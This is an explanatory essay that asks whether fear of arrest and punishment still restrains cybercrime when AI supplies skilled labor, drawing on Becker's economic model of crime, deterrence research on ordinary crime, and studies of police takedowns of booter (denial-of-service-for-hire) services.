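# Does criminal deterrence still limit cyber offense when AI supplies the skilled labor?

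## What is thought to hold cybercrime back?

Cybercrime in the narrow sense means offenses that require a computer or a network, such as breaking into other people's systems, stealing or encrypting the data on them, or flooding a website with traffic until it fails. The wider sense also includes fraud and other old crimes that have moved online. The usual explanations for why there isn't more cybercrime are that attackers fear arrest and that few people have the skill to attack, and most of those who do can earn a good living lawfully. AI models can now do much of the skilled work, so it matters how much each of these restraints was limiting cybercrime.

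Cybercriminals have plenty of poorly defended targets. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of the password), and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. Most such firms still avoid harm. Murphy and Stone think this is because many steps of an attack have needed trained people, and there are far fewer trained attackers than badly defended companies.

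### Who the attackers are

Attackers vary widely in skill. In a January 2024 assessment, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorted them into three tiers. The bottom tier, with novice skill, included opportunistic criminals, less able hackers for hire and hacktivists (people who attack for a political cause). The middle tier included organized crime groups, capable states and companies that sell to states. The top tier included only the most capable states, which have ample money and experts.

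For legal questions, it helps to group hackers by whom they work for as well as by skill. Novices, whom other hackers call "skids", run tools that someone else wrote and that they barely understand. Professional criminals attack for a living, usually as part of a larger business. State hackers spy, sabotage and sometimes steal for the same government that would have to arrest them.

These people trade with each other, and Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) trace how that trade developed in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. In the 1980s, a small number of fairly skilled enthusiasts built their own tools to break into networks. Larger communities formed in the 1990s, and beginners learned by using tools made by more experienced hackers. Hackers then began selling tools to outsiders, who could not get them to work, so a second trade developed in helping customers. Sellers found that it paid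 better to keep the tools and rent out their use with support included. This led to cybercrime-as-a-service, a market in which criminals rent tools, access and support instead of building their own tools.

Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, shows how the market divides the work. One group writes and maintains the software, and an affiliate uses it to carry out the attack and shares the proceeds. The affiliate may have bought access to the victim's network from an initial access broker, who specializes in breaking into networks and selling access to them. Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 (*Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026*, 2026). Novices typically enter the market through online forums, which offer tutorials, recruitment and stolen data. States buy in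 this market too, and Europol describes those who mount disruptive operations for political ends as just another customer of the same services.

So novices with money can rent much of what they cannot build themselves, and anyone who claims that skill is scarce has to account for that.

### Becker's rule

The standard way to reason about all this comes from the economist Gary Becker (1968), whose paper *Crime and Punishment* treated offending as a choice like any other. People become criminals, on this account, because their costs and benefits differ from other people's, and not because their basic motives do. A person commits an offense if the expected utility (the average satisfaction, weighted by how likely each outcome is) exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Becker writes the expected utility of an offense as

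EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offense, including any thrill or prestige as well as money. The probability of conviction is p, the punishment expressed as a sum of money is f, and U converts income into satisfaction. The offender keeps the income either way, but with probability p is also punished. For someone indifferent to risk, the expression simplifies to Y − pf.

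Becker has no separate term for what the offense costs to carry out. Taking that cost out of Y, and putting the lawful alternative on the other side, gives a rule that is easier to use. A person offends when

Y − c − pf > w

where c is the cost of carrying out the offense, including the cost of learning or hiring the skill, and w is what the person could earn lawfully with the same effort. Y now means the gain before costs.

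The term pf is the legal risk. Scarce talent affects c, which is high for people without skill, and w, which is usually high for people with it. As an invented example, suppose an attack would bring in $60,000, the chance of conviction (p) is 2 percent, and a conviction is as bad as losing $500,000 (f). Then pf is $10,000.

| Person | Y | c | pf | Y − c − pf | w | Offends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
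| Programmer, good job market | 60,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 70,000 | No |
| Programmer, poor job market | 60,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 20,000 | Yes |
| Novice | 60,000 | 45,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | No |
| Novice with capable AI | 60,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 20,000 | Yes |

Murphy and Stone note that cybercrime is more attractive to skilled people where there is no substantial technology industry to hire them.

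The two people who stay out of cybercrime would do so even if they had no chance of being convicted. The well-paid programmer would be giving up $70,000 to make $55,000, and the novice $20,000 to make $15,000. Once AI has cut the novice's costs, the threat of punishment is the only restraint left in the table, and a 2 percent chance of conviction is too low to deter this person. It would have to exceed 7 percent. Real figures might be quite different, but the example shows why low crime in the past is poor evidence that deterrence was working, since deterrence may hardly have been tested.

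The table simplifies by giving everyone the same f. Becker points out that people who could earn more outside prison lose more from a term of a given length. Good lawful pay therefore makes the punishment more severe as well as making the alternative to crime more attractive. The same threat may deter someone with poor prospects much less than it deters a software engineer, and cheaper skill would draw in more people with poor prospects.

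Becker also discussed an old belief among judges, that the certainty of punishment (p) matters more than its severity (f). Doubling the chance of conviction while halving the sentence leaves the expected punishment (pf) unchanged, so it would deter a person indifferent to risk just as much as before. If offenders do respond more to certainty than to severity, in Becker's framework they must like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. Here p is the offender's own estimate of the chance of conviction, which may be badly wrong.

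### Deterrence, incapacitation and defense

Deterrence, strictly, means that people refrain from crime because they fear arrest and punishment. Attacks can also fall for other reasons. In *Deterrence in Cyberspace*, the criminologist David Maimon (2020) traces the idea of deterrence to the eighteenth-century writer Cesare Beccaria and separates its effect on the general public from its effect on people who have already been through the courts. Offenders may also carry on but do less so as to reduce their risk, which criminologists call restrictive deterrence. In an experiment that Maimon and colleagues published in 2014, researchers set up decoy computers at a large American university and showed some intruders a warning banner. The banner did not reduce the number of intrusions or end them at once, but intruders who saw it stayed for a shorter time on average, an effect that a simple count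 of attacks would have missed.

Incapacitation prevents crime by keeping offenders in custody or taking away their tools. It works even on offenders who do not fear punishment, because it does not rely on their choosing not to offend. Becker briefly notes that a switch from fines to imprisonment should reduce offenses at least temporarily, because people cannot commit them while in prison.

Defense works on the other side of the rule, by lowering the expected gain or raising the cost. WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself between machines in 2017, hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused losses of more than $4 billion, by Murphy and Stone's account, though its victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months before, and machines with the patch were immune. Investigators traced the attack to North Korea, and American prosecutors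 filed a complaint against Park Jin Hyok in 2018. The complaint did not itself put him in prison, and it came too late to protect any computer from WannaCry.

A police operation can set off several of these effects at once. In June 2025 European police closed Archetyp Market, an online drug marketplace with more than 600,000 users, and arrested its administrator in Barcelona. The arrest and the loss of the servers were incapacitation. Soon afterwards two other large markets, Abacus and MGM Grand, shut down. Europol suspects that their administrators chose to disappear with their customers' money rather than risk a seizure, which would be a form of deterrence. In July a new market called BlackOps opened with 41,942 listings, and by the end of November it had 63,979, an example of displacement, in which crime moves elsewhere instead of stopping. Counting only the closures would therefore overstate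 the operation's effect. These markets sold drugs rather than hacking tools, but the same effects need to be separated when interpreting cybercrime figures.

### The argument under test

With these pieces in place, the worry about AI and cybercrime comes down to four steps:

1. Legal risk restrains attackers.
2. Scarce skill restrains them too.
3. AI supplies the skill.
4. Therefore attacks rise, unless something else holds them down.

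Murphy and Stone make nearly this argument. They add that AI may reduce criminals' legal risk by removing the human habits and reused code that help investigators identify attackers. They explicitly assume that models will keep improving and that criminals can get hold of ones that will carry out their requests.

The best evidence on whether legal risk restrains attackers would compare offending before and after a change in the chance of arrest, or compare hackers the police can reach with similar hackers they cannot. Murphy and Stone give reasons to expect an effect: investigators have identified many perpetrators with high confidence, extradition treaties extend enforcement across borders, and governments pressure their own hackers to avoid trouble abroad. Maimon reports that other scholars expect threats of punishment to matter little online, because anonymity is easy and attackers learn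 by trial and error that they will probably get away with it. For crime in general, Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, found considerable evidence that offending responds to police and to good lawful jobs, and far less evidence that it responds to severe sentences. This broadly fits Becker's rule, though police patrols have no obvious counterpart on the internet.

If skill is scarce, criminals should compete to hire it, and novices should fail for lack of it. Murphy and Stone point to the ransomware group Conti, whose internal records listed open positions that required real training. Hughes and colleagues argue instead that most cybercrime runs on ready-made code and scripts, and that success depends more on administration, customer management and getting the money out than on technical skill. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025)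 reports a workshop at which experts made a similar point about ransomware, saying that the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is getting a group to accept you. The ransomware group LockBit, for example, asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. But workshop participants also said that the technical parts of an attack take the most time, and that AI could drastically shorten them. Skill might therefore limit how many attacks an established group can carry out, even if it does not determine who can join.

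Assessing the claim that AI supplies the skill requires evidence of how criminals use models, as well as tests of what the models can do. The sources disagree about criminal use. Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels and found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier. People who could already program got some use out of coding assistants, while novices did better with ready-made scripts. A month later, Europol wrote that AI tools were lowering the barrier to entry. The findings differ partly because the two looked in different places, with Hughes and colleagues deliberately leaving out serious organized crime and state hackers. Models have also improved a good deal since their paper, which dates from March 2026. The forum posts are more direct evidence of what novices were doing, but they are a weak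 guide to what novices will do with better models.

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, while their goals stay much the same. In November 2026 the agency's head, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. But in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) also reported that experts had not so far seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly found software flaws.

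The delay could simply be a lag. It could also mean that people misunderstood one of the restraints, or that something else now limits cybercrime. The experts at the ransomware workshop raised the possibility that a group able to attack far more often might choose not to, because so many attacks would be too risky and would draw attention. This would be restrictive deterrence, in which the law limits how much each group attacks without reducing the number of groups.

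## What does research on ordinary crime say about punishment and job prospects?

For a long time, studies of police and crime gave Becker's rule little support. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) cites a 1988 survey of 22 papers, 18 of which reported that more police went with more crime or made no difference. The likely reason is that cities with more crime hire more police, so a simple comparison between cities can't separate the effect of police on crime from the effect of crime on police. Comparisons of prison sentences have the same flaw. The most useful studies therefore examine cases where policing or sentencing changed for reasons unrelated to local crime.

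### A police guard in Buenos Aires

On July 18, 1994, terrorists bombed the main Jewish center in Buenos Aires, killing 85 people. A week later the federal government assigned a 24-hour police guard to every Jewish and Muslim building in the country. The government chose these locations for reasons unrelated to car theft, but the guards stood on streets where many cars were parked.

Di Tella and Schargrodsky obtained police records of car thefts from April to December 1994 for 876 blocks in three neighborhoods. Jewish institutions stood on 37 of the blocks. Car theft is a good crime to study because victims report 87 percent of car thefts in the city, compared with 29 percent of all crimes. They need a police report to claim on their insurance. The researchers measured how thefts changed on guarded blocks after the guards arrived and subtracted the change on blocks farther away. This method,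 called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between blocks and any trend they share.

The guarded blocks averaged 0.081 fewer thefts a month than expected from the comparison. That is a 75 percent reduction relative to the average of 0.108 on blocks more than two blocks from a guard. There was no lasting reduction on blocks one or two blocks from a guard.

These figures also give a rough elasticity. In one of the neighborhoods, the average block had about 0.31 of a police officer before the bombing. A permanent guard raised that to 1, an increase of 223 percent. Dividing the 75 percent fall in thefts by 223 gives an elasticity of −0.33, meaning that 10 percent more police would reduce thefts by about 3 percent. If only 60 percent of the original officers were out on patrol, the elasticity shrinks to −0.17. The guards cost far more than the car thefts they prevented, at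 $3,428 per block per month compared with about $680 worth of cars.

The design separates deterrence from incapacitation. Arrests would have lowered thefts across whole neighborhoods, because a jailed thief can't steal on any block. Thefts fell only where an officer stood, which suggests that thieves were still at large and chose to leave those cars alone.

The thieves may have stolen other cars instead. *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, a reanalysis by Donohue, Ho and Leahy with the same title as the original study, divided the unguarded blocks into near ones (one to three blocks from a guard) and far ones. It compared blocks that matched exactly on neighborhood, earlier thefts and the presence of a bank, gas station or public building. Thefts on near blocks rose by 0.06 per block per month, or about 13 a month in total, while guarded and far blocks showed no clear difference. But the matching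 left only 21 guarded blocks, and 15 of those had recorded no thefts before the bombing, so thefts on those 15 could not fall. Donohue and colleagues say that the data do not allow firm conclusions. It still seems likely that thieves avoided the guards, but it is much less clear how many thefts this prevented across the city.

Experiments with police patrols give better evidence on displacement. *Deterrence*, Nagin's later restatement of his influential 2013 review, describes a randomized trial in Minneapolis that roughly doubled patrols at some of the city's worst spots. Calls to the police about crime at those spots fell by 6 to 13 percent, which implies an elasticity of around −0.1. Seven of nine evaluations of such "hot spots" policing found significant reductions in crime. There was no sign that much of the crime had moved to the surrounding streets, and in some places it fell there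 too.

### Twenty-five years for a third offense

California's "three strikes" law threatens people who have two convictions for certain serious or violent felonies, known as strikes, with 25 years or more in prison for another. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007) measures the effect of the threat alone by comparing people with one strike who went on trial for a second. Some were convicted as charged, and others were convicted of a lesser offense that does not count as a strike. The two groups have similar records, but only the first now faces the third-strike penalty, and that difference is due in good part to luck at trial.

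The group with two strikes went on to have about 20 percent fewer arrests than the group with a lesser conviction. Incapacitation cannot easily explain the gap, because the two groups had spent similar amounts of time in prison and neither was yet serving a third-strike sentence. The groups might still differ in some other way, so Helland and Tabarrok made the same comparison in states without a three-strikes law, where the outcome of the trial carries no threat of a third-strike sentence.

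So severity can deter, but this result took an enormous increase in it. Nagin reports that, by Helland and Tabarrok's own accounting, the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. Other increases in severity have done less. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took over gun-crime cases against people with felony records, who then faced much longer sentences, but researchers found no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, penalties jump when offenders turn 18 and enter the adult courts, but offending hardly changes at that age.

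Short jail sentences can deter effectively when they are nearly certain. In one randomized trial that Nagin describes, the threat of an imminent, brief jail term gave people a strong incentive to pay their overdue court fines. Nagin interprets the evidence as showing that some prison time deters much more than none, but that adding years to an already long sentence deters hardly anyone else.

Time in prison also does not seem to frighten people out of reoffending. In the United States, half of those who leave prison return within three years, according to *Encouraging Desistance from Crime* (Doleac, 2023). That figure alone does not measure prison's effect, since courts imprison people who were likely to reoffend anyway. But Nagin and colleagues compared prison with punishments such as probation and concluded that prison has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it.

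### Why getting caught matters more

The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for policymakers, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment." Nagin's claim is narrower. A conviction requires an arrest, a prosecution and a guilty verdict, each with its own probability, and nearly all the evidence that certainty deters concerns the probability of arrest. Very little evidence addresses whether a higher chance of prison after arrest would deter anyone.

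Arrest is costly in itself, because family, friends and employers find out. A slightly fuller version of Becker's legal risk takes this into account:

expected cost = a × (s + q × f)

Here a is the chance of arrest, s is the informal cost of being arrested, q is the chance of conviction after an arrest, and f is the formal punishment. (The p of the simpler rule is a × q.) With a 4 percent chance of arrest, a 50 percent chance of conviction after it, a punishment as bad as losing $500,000 and an informal cost of $250,000, the expected cost is $20,000. Doubling the punishment raises it to $30,000, while doubling the chance of arrest raises it to $40,000, because a higher chance of arrest increases both the expected informal cost and the expected punishment.

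Impatience has a similar effect. Suppose an offender gives each year in prison 20 percent less weight than the year before. A 10-year sentence then carries about 4.5 times the weight of the first year alone, and a 20-year sentence about 4.9 times. Doubling the sentence makes the threat only 11 percent worse. Impatient offenders can therefore respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, even if they have no taste for risk.

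Nagin thinks that most of the deterrence from policing comes from police acting as sentinels, whose presence stops a crime before it happens, rather than as apprehension agents, who catch someone afterwards. Faster responses to emergency calls have not led to more arrests, mainly because people usually call long after the offender has left. Better detective work probably does not raise the risk of arrest much either.

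### Wages and job loss

Chalfin and McCrary's review found stronger evidence for the effect of lawful work on crime than for the effect of long sentences. *Market Wages and Youth Crime* (Grogger 1998) provides the best-known estimate for wages, using a large American survey of young people to model how they divide their time between work and crime. Grogger estimated that a 10 percent rise in wages would cut the share of young people who commit crimes by roughly 6 to 9 percent (an elasticity of −0.6 to −0.9), according to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Higher Youth Wages Mean Lower Crime Rates*. Real wages for young men in full-time work had fallen by 20.3 percent since the mid-1970s, which on the same estimate would have raised participation in crime by 12 to 18 percent.

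Grogger's estimate depends on the model being right. People who are drawn to crime may earn less for other reasons, and a criminal record lowers wages, so low pay and crime can be correlated even if low pay doesn't cause crime. Mass layoffs offer a cleaner test, because a firm that dismisses hundreds of people at once does not select them by how likely they are to commit crimes.

Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio (2022), in *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil*, linked the employment, court and welfare records of Brazil's male workers. They used records from 2009 to 2017 to compare men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with similar men who did not. Being laid off raised a man's probability of committing a crime, measured by prosecutions, by 23 percent. The rise was only slightly smaller among sons who lived with the laid-off men.

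A simple reading of Becker's rule doesn't easily explain the sons' crimes, since their fathers were the ones who had lost jobs. Evidence on unemployment benefits suggests a better explanation. Britto and colleagues used cutoffs in the eligibility rules to compare men who just qualified for benefits with men who just missed out. The benefits completely offset the rise in crime during the three to five months they were paid, especially among men who were short of cash, but the effect disappeared when the payments ended. If the men had turned to crime because they had more free time, the money should not have made so much difference. Britto and colleagues think lack of cash and psychological stress were the main causes.

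Gould, Weinberg and Mustard (2002) argue that crime should respond more to lasting changes in the labor market than to brief unemployment, because learning a criminal trade takes time and a prison record lasts for years. Someone who expects to be back at work within months has good reason not to learn the trade or risk the record. The argument seems to apply especially well to crimes that require training.

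### The risk offenders believe in

The chance of conviction in Becker's rule is the offender's own estimate, right or wrong. NSI (2024), an American research company, reviewed research on such estimates and found that they often, but not always, affect how frequently people break rules. It ranked the likelihood of punishment as most important, followed by its speed and then its severity. The ranking of speed is less certain than the other two. Nagin notes that speed is hard to measure and little studied, and that its effect is unclear even in theory, because some people would rather get a punishment over with.

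Beliefs about punishment can also change without a clear change in behavior. The economist Randi Hjalmarsson used survey data to study young American men as they reached the age at which adult courts take over. On average, their estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points, but Hjalmarsson found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

In Buenos Aires, thieves seem to have learned by observation. In August, the first full month of the guards, thefts also fell on blocks next to the guarded ones, but this effect then disappeared. Di Tella and Schargrodsky suspect that thieves avoided the neighboring blocks until they noticed that the officers never left their posts.

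An arrest that potential offenders never hear about cannot deter them. The risk of arrest is also hard to estimate from the number of arrests per reported crime because, as Nagin points out, that ratio leaves out the opportunities people passed up as too dangerous. A low ratio could mean that the police are ineffective, or that offenders are good at avoiding the riskier targets.

### What carries over to cybercrime

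The best-supported finding, that visible police deter crime, is the least applicable to cybercrime. One guard in Buenos Aires protected about 100 meters of street. Someone who breaks into a network from another city never passes an officer. Most police work on cybercrime starts after the attack, and Nagin found the least evidence of deterrence for that kind of policing. The −0.33 estimate is therefore not a sound basis for forecasting ransomware.

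Fraud is probably a better guide to cyber offense than car theft is, since fraudsters also work at a distance and out of sight. According to an account that Nagin cites, when German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected, evidently because patrols had done less to prevent it. In the records that Britto and colleagues used for the Brazilian study, robbery cases were several times as likely as fraud cases to involve someone caught in the act, according to the study's supplement. This evidence is a reason to doubt that findings about street crime apply to fraudsters, but it doesn't show that they are undeterred, since they may fear an investigation months later.

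The owner of a network can do some of a sentinel's work by watching for intruders and telling them they are being watched. The warning banner in Maimon's experiment shortened intrusions but did not reduce their number, a much weaker result than a 75 percent fall.

These findings are even harder to apply to crime across borders. In the formula above, the chance of arrest multiplies everything else, so if it is close to zero, the length of the sentence hardly matters. The Californians with two strikes lived where the police could find them. A hacker in a safe haven has as much reason to ignore a 50-year sentence as a 25-year one, unless he plans to travel abroad. The informal penalties may also be weaker if his neighbors don't much mind crimes against foreigners.

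Displacement is also easier online. California's attorney general welcomed the "staggering" growth in the number of parolees leaving the state after the three-strikes law. Helland and Tabarrok (2009) observe in *Measuring Criminal Spillovers* that an offender's departure benefits California but harms another state, which gives each state a reason to spend too much on driving offenders out. Unlike those parolees, a cybercriminal can switch to victims in another country without moving, so the reassuring results from hot spots policing may not hold online.

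Long sentences are probably less useful against young offenders, and job prospects more important. Eighteen-year-olds in Florida barely reacted to facing the adult courts, so there is little reason to expect teenage hackers to react to a longer maximum sentence. Grogger found that wage differences explain a substantial part of why offending varies with age, and a teenager with no job has little lawful income to give up. Many young offenders would also stop offending without being locked up for long. Nagin cites American figures showing that released prisoners aged 40 or over were 56 percent less likely than those aged 24 or under to be rearrested for a violent crime within three years.

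The guards in Buenos Aires reduced thefts of expensive and cheap cars by similar proportions, so deterrence does not seem to weaken as the potential gain grows, at least within the range of used-car prices. A large ransom is well outside that range. In the earlier invented example, a novice with capable AI expected $60,000 from an attack, and a 7 percent chance of conviction was enough to deter the novice. If the expected gain were $200,000 and nothing else changed, the chance would have to be 35 percent.

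Better wages would not do much to deter that person either. A raise from $20,000 to $22,000 changes the decision only for people whose net gain from crime lies between those two figures. Grogger's young offenders could be near that margin because their crimes paid badly. Many small-time cybercriminals may be near it too, and the research on wages and job loss should apply to them with little change. But it is a poor guide to how a successful ransomware affiliate would respond to a better job offer.

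## Do arrests and takedowns reduce cybercrime?

The best evidence comes from booters, one of the pettiest kinds of cybercrime. These websites sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. About $20 buys a month of attacks lasting a few minutes each, enough to cut off a home internet connection or a poorly protected website. Customers need no technical skill, and most are young people who use the attacks to throw opponents out of online games, though some have disrupted school exams. Police in several countries have acted against booters repeatedly since 2015, and researchers can count the attacks almost as they happen, which is rarely possible with other crimes.

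Police action can make cybercriminals fear punishment, take away their tools, and make customers in criminal markets distrust sellers. Better AI might weaken the last two effects, because a model could replace a lost tool or a dishonest seller, but the person using it could still go to prison.

### Counting the attacks

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, counted attacks in two ways. The first count came from decoy servers resembling the badly configured machines that booters misuse to multiply their traffic. When a booter tries to use a decoy, the decoy records the intended victim and passes nothing on. The second count came from the booters themselves, most of which advertise a running total of their attacks. Although these totals are advertising, they behaved statistically like real data and dropped at the same times as the decoy counts.

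Attacks were increasing over the period and also varied with the school holidays, so a fall after an arrest might only mean that term had started. The researchers therefore fitted a model of roughly this form:

log(expected attacks in a week) = trend + season + b × D

D is 1 during the weeks when a police action might be having an effect and 0 otherwise. A negative coefficient b on D means fewer attacks than the trend and the season predict. For the FBI's action of December 2018, b was −0.393. Since e^b is about 0.675, attacks were about 32 percent below the expected level.

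Between June 2016 and April 2019 the model showed five significant drops, each close to a known event:

| Event | Date | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section | October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| British court sentences a man over the vDOS booter | December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators | April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
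| American court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software | October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and arrests three operators | December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers found the drops first and then looked for events to explain them. About a dozen police actions and court cases took place in those three years, so an unrelated drop had a fair chance of falling near one. Comparing countries helps test whether an action caused a drop. Most attacks on gamers come from other gamers in the same country, so an action that changed behavior should reduce attacks most in countries where people heard about it or used the service.

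### Arrests and sentences

A British court passed the vDOS sentence, but attacks on Britain fell by only 20 percent, compared with 37 percent for Russia and 30 percent for France, and attacks on the United States hardly changed. If deterrence caused these falls, it is hard to see why a British sentence would frighten Russians more than Britons. The 40 percent fall around the Mirai sentence is the largest in the table, but other events were disrupting the market at the time. In a follow-up paper, *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021) attribute the drops around both sentences to other causes, such as large booters closing temporarily for their own reasons. Longer sentences also did not bring larger drops.

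The 2021 paper also counted 45 arrests in five police campaigns. Three of the campaigns, with 38 of the arrests, had no measurable effect on attacks. The other two were the Webstresser and FBI actions, which also closed services that much of the market relied on.

Interviews with nine booter operators, and messages from the chat channels where they dealt with customers, help explain why arrests did so little. Operators outside the United States and Europe felt fairly safe. Customers thought they were too unimportant to interest the police, and one wrote, "The FBI has no control over France." The researchers found no discussion of sentences in the channels. Operators who heard of a conviction tended to assume that the person had made a mistake they would avoid. The operators thought they were unlikely to be arrested, which was about right for most of them.

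Evidence from spam research is also mixed on whether publicity about punishment deters offenders. Maimon reviews studies by Kigerl, who collected junk mail at decoy addresses and compared its volume with news coverage of an American anti-spam law. Spam volume was lower when trials received more coverage, but higher when spammers' detention did. Maimon also found no research on whether punishing online offenders stops them from reoffending.

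### Seizing what the market depends on

The longest drop in the table followed the closure of the booter section on HackForums, then the main place to advertise and compare booters. The forum's owner closed it after an FBI agent phoned and warned of legal consequences if it stayed open. The threat of punishment clearly worked here, but on one person whom the FBI could easily find and who could do without the section. Booter customers faced no new threat, but they lost the place where they found sellers and learned which ones to trust, and later attempts to build a replacement failed.

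The Webstresser seizure removed the largest booter of its day, with more than 151,000 registered users. Its customers lost their accounts and any money in them, and smaller booters that resold its attacks lost their supplier. After about three weeks the market looked much as it had before. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, more than doubled, which the researchers interpret as revenge, so fear of the Dutch police probably didn't cause the brief fall in attacks elsewhere.

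The FBI's action in December 2018 had a larger effect because it closed two of the three biggest booters at once. Only the larger booters ran their own attack infrastructure for long, and one operator told the researchers that 70 percent of his capacity came from other sites. The market therefore depended on a few people who managed servers, a job they found tedious. Several quit after the seizures, and one said in an interview that the work was no longer worth the risk.

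That is deterrence in the strict sense, and it fits Becker's rule, since a modest increase in legal risk is enough to deter someone who was gaining little. But only a handful of server managers were deterred. Their customers mostly stopped attacking because the service was no longer available. Attacks began to grow again in March, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name.

### The takedown of 2022 and 2023

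In December 2022 the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) and the Dutch police began a much larger campaign. On December 14 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating. American police arrested six people and the NCA arrested an 18-year-old. The NCA had also set up fake booters, which let visitors register and then warned them that they were dealing with the police. A second wave on May 5, 2023, took 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in the first wave.

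Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured both waves with four attack datasets. They also ran the page that replaced the seized sites, which let them observe customers' visits. After the first wave, 25 of the 48 booters returned, half of them within 19 hours. After the second, all 11 returned, with a median delay of 42 hours.

The first wave of booter takedowns cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 percent, but the effect lasted six weeks at most. This may overstate the effect, because two of the four datasets also show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The second wave had no significant effect in any of the four datasets. Twelve days after the first seizures, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Evidence based policing (of booters)*, a blog post by a Cambridge researcher, had reported that booter activity was down by about half and predicted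 that the disruption would last well over six weeks.

The two waves probably had different effects because of which operators were left. Many of the booters seized in the first wave were probably sidelines that their operators were ready to drop. One departing operator wrote that the income was risky and unsustainable because more police action was coming. A later message offered freelance programming in several languages, at low prices for small projects. People like this can earn money lawfully, and a seizure can persuade them to do so. By May many of the less committed operators had gone, and those who remained had learned to buy a new domain quickly. Nine booters lost domains in both waves, and after the second wave their median time from registering a new domain to working again was one hour.

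Customers' behavior is harder to interpret. The revived sites drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones, although their names were nearly the same. Some customers may have been frightened, others may not have found the new address, and others may have suspected a trap, as the NCA wanted. The seizures also made the market less trustworthy, apparently by accident. American courts would authorize seizures only of booters that the FBI had shown to work, so the fraudulent ones stayed up. Light Blue Touchpaper estimated that perhaps half of the booters still running did not deliver any attacks.

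Total attacks recovered within weeks, as new booters opened and customers found other services, which suggests that fear was not the main reason for the drop in visits. Only about 2 percent of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies, which hide the visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. Customers might have taken so few precautions because they weren't afraid, but they could equally have lacked the know-how.

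Vu and colleagues found that more HackForums users expected arrests than five years earlier, when most had mocked the abilities of the British police. Far fewer now claimed that booters were legal. But the number of attacks had already recovered, so the stronger belief in punishment seems to have had little effect on the total amount of crime. Similarly, the young Americans in Hjalmarsson's study thought jail more likely but did not clearly offend less.

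### What a booter earns

If running a booter pays well enough, operators might knowingly accept the risk. Smirnova and Holt (2024), in *Exploring and Estimating the Revenues of Cybercrime-As-Service Providers*, examined 42 booters operating in 2019 and early 2020, after the FBI's first big seizure. To estimate revenue, they multiplied the advertised prices by half the number of customers the sites claimed, because many people who register never pay. They also had to guess how customers divided between cheap and expensive subscriptions.

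Estimated revenue per booter, using median prices and customer numbers, was $8,841 to $29,836, based on a year of monthly subscriptions plus some one-time lifetime subscriptions. Using averages, the estimate was $59,840 to more than $238,000. The averages are higher because of a few very large booters, including one that claimed 301,097 customers. A typical operator's revenue was probably much closer to the lower range, and the operator would have had to pay for servers and perhaps share the money with others.

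Smirnova and Holt conclude that the money may be enough to outweigh the risk of arrest, but they do not measure that risk. Becker's rule gives a rough estimate of how high it must be to deter someone. Suppose an operator clears $20,000 a year and has no lawful job to give up. If a conviction is as bad as losing $500,000, a 4 percent yearly chance of conviction is enough to deter. But courts have often given these offenders only suspended sentences, probation or a few months in prison. If a conviction is only as bad as losing $100,000, the yearly chance has to reach 20 percent.

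Booter operators in an earlier study worried more about losing their payment systems than about the police, and they may have been right. After PayPal closed accounts connected to booters, only 11 percent of the vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to bitcoin, according to research described in the 2019 paper by Collier and colleagues. The closures made paying more trouble but gave the other 89 percent no new reason to fear prison. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested the two men accused of running it.

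### Do warnings work?

Warnings are the best test of whether fear deters people, because they leave the tools and the sellers in place. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA used Google ads to warn young people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds.

Attacks on Britain had been growing along with attacks on the United States. On an index that starts at 100 in June 2016, the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 during 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. British growth resumed a few months after the ads stopped. This pattern suggests that the ads kept new customers out but had little effect on existing ones, who no longer needed to search.

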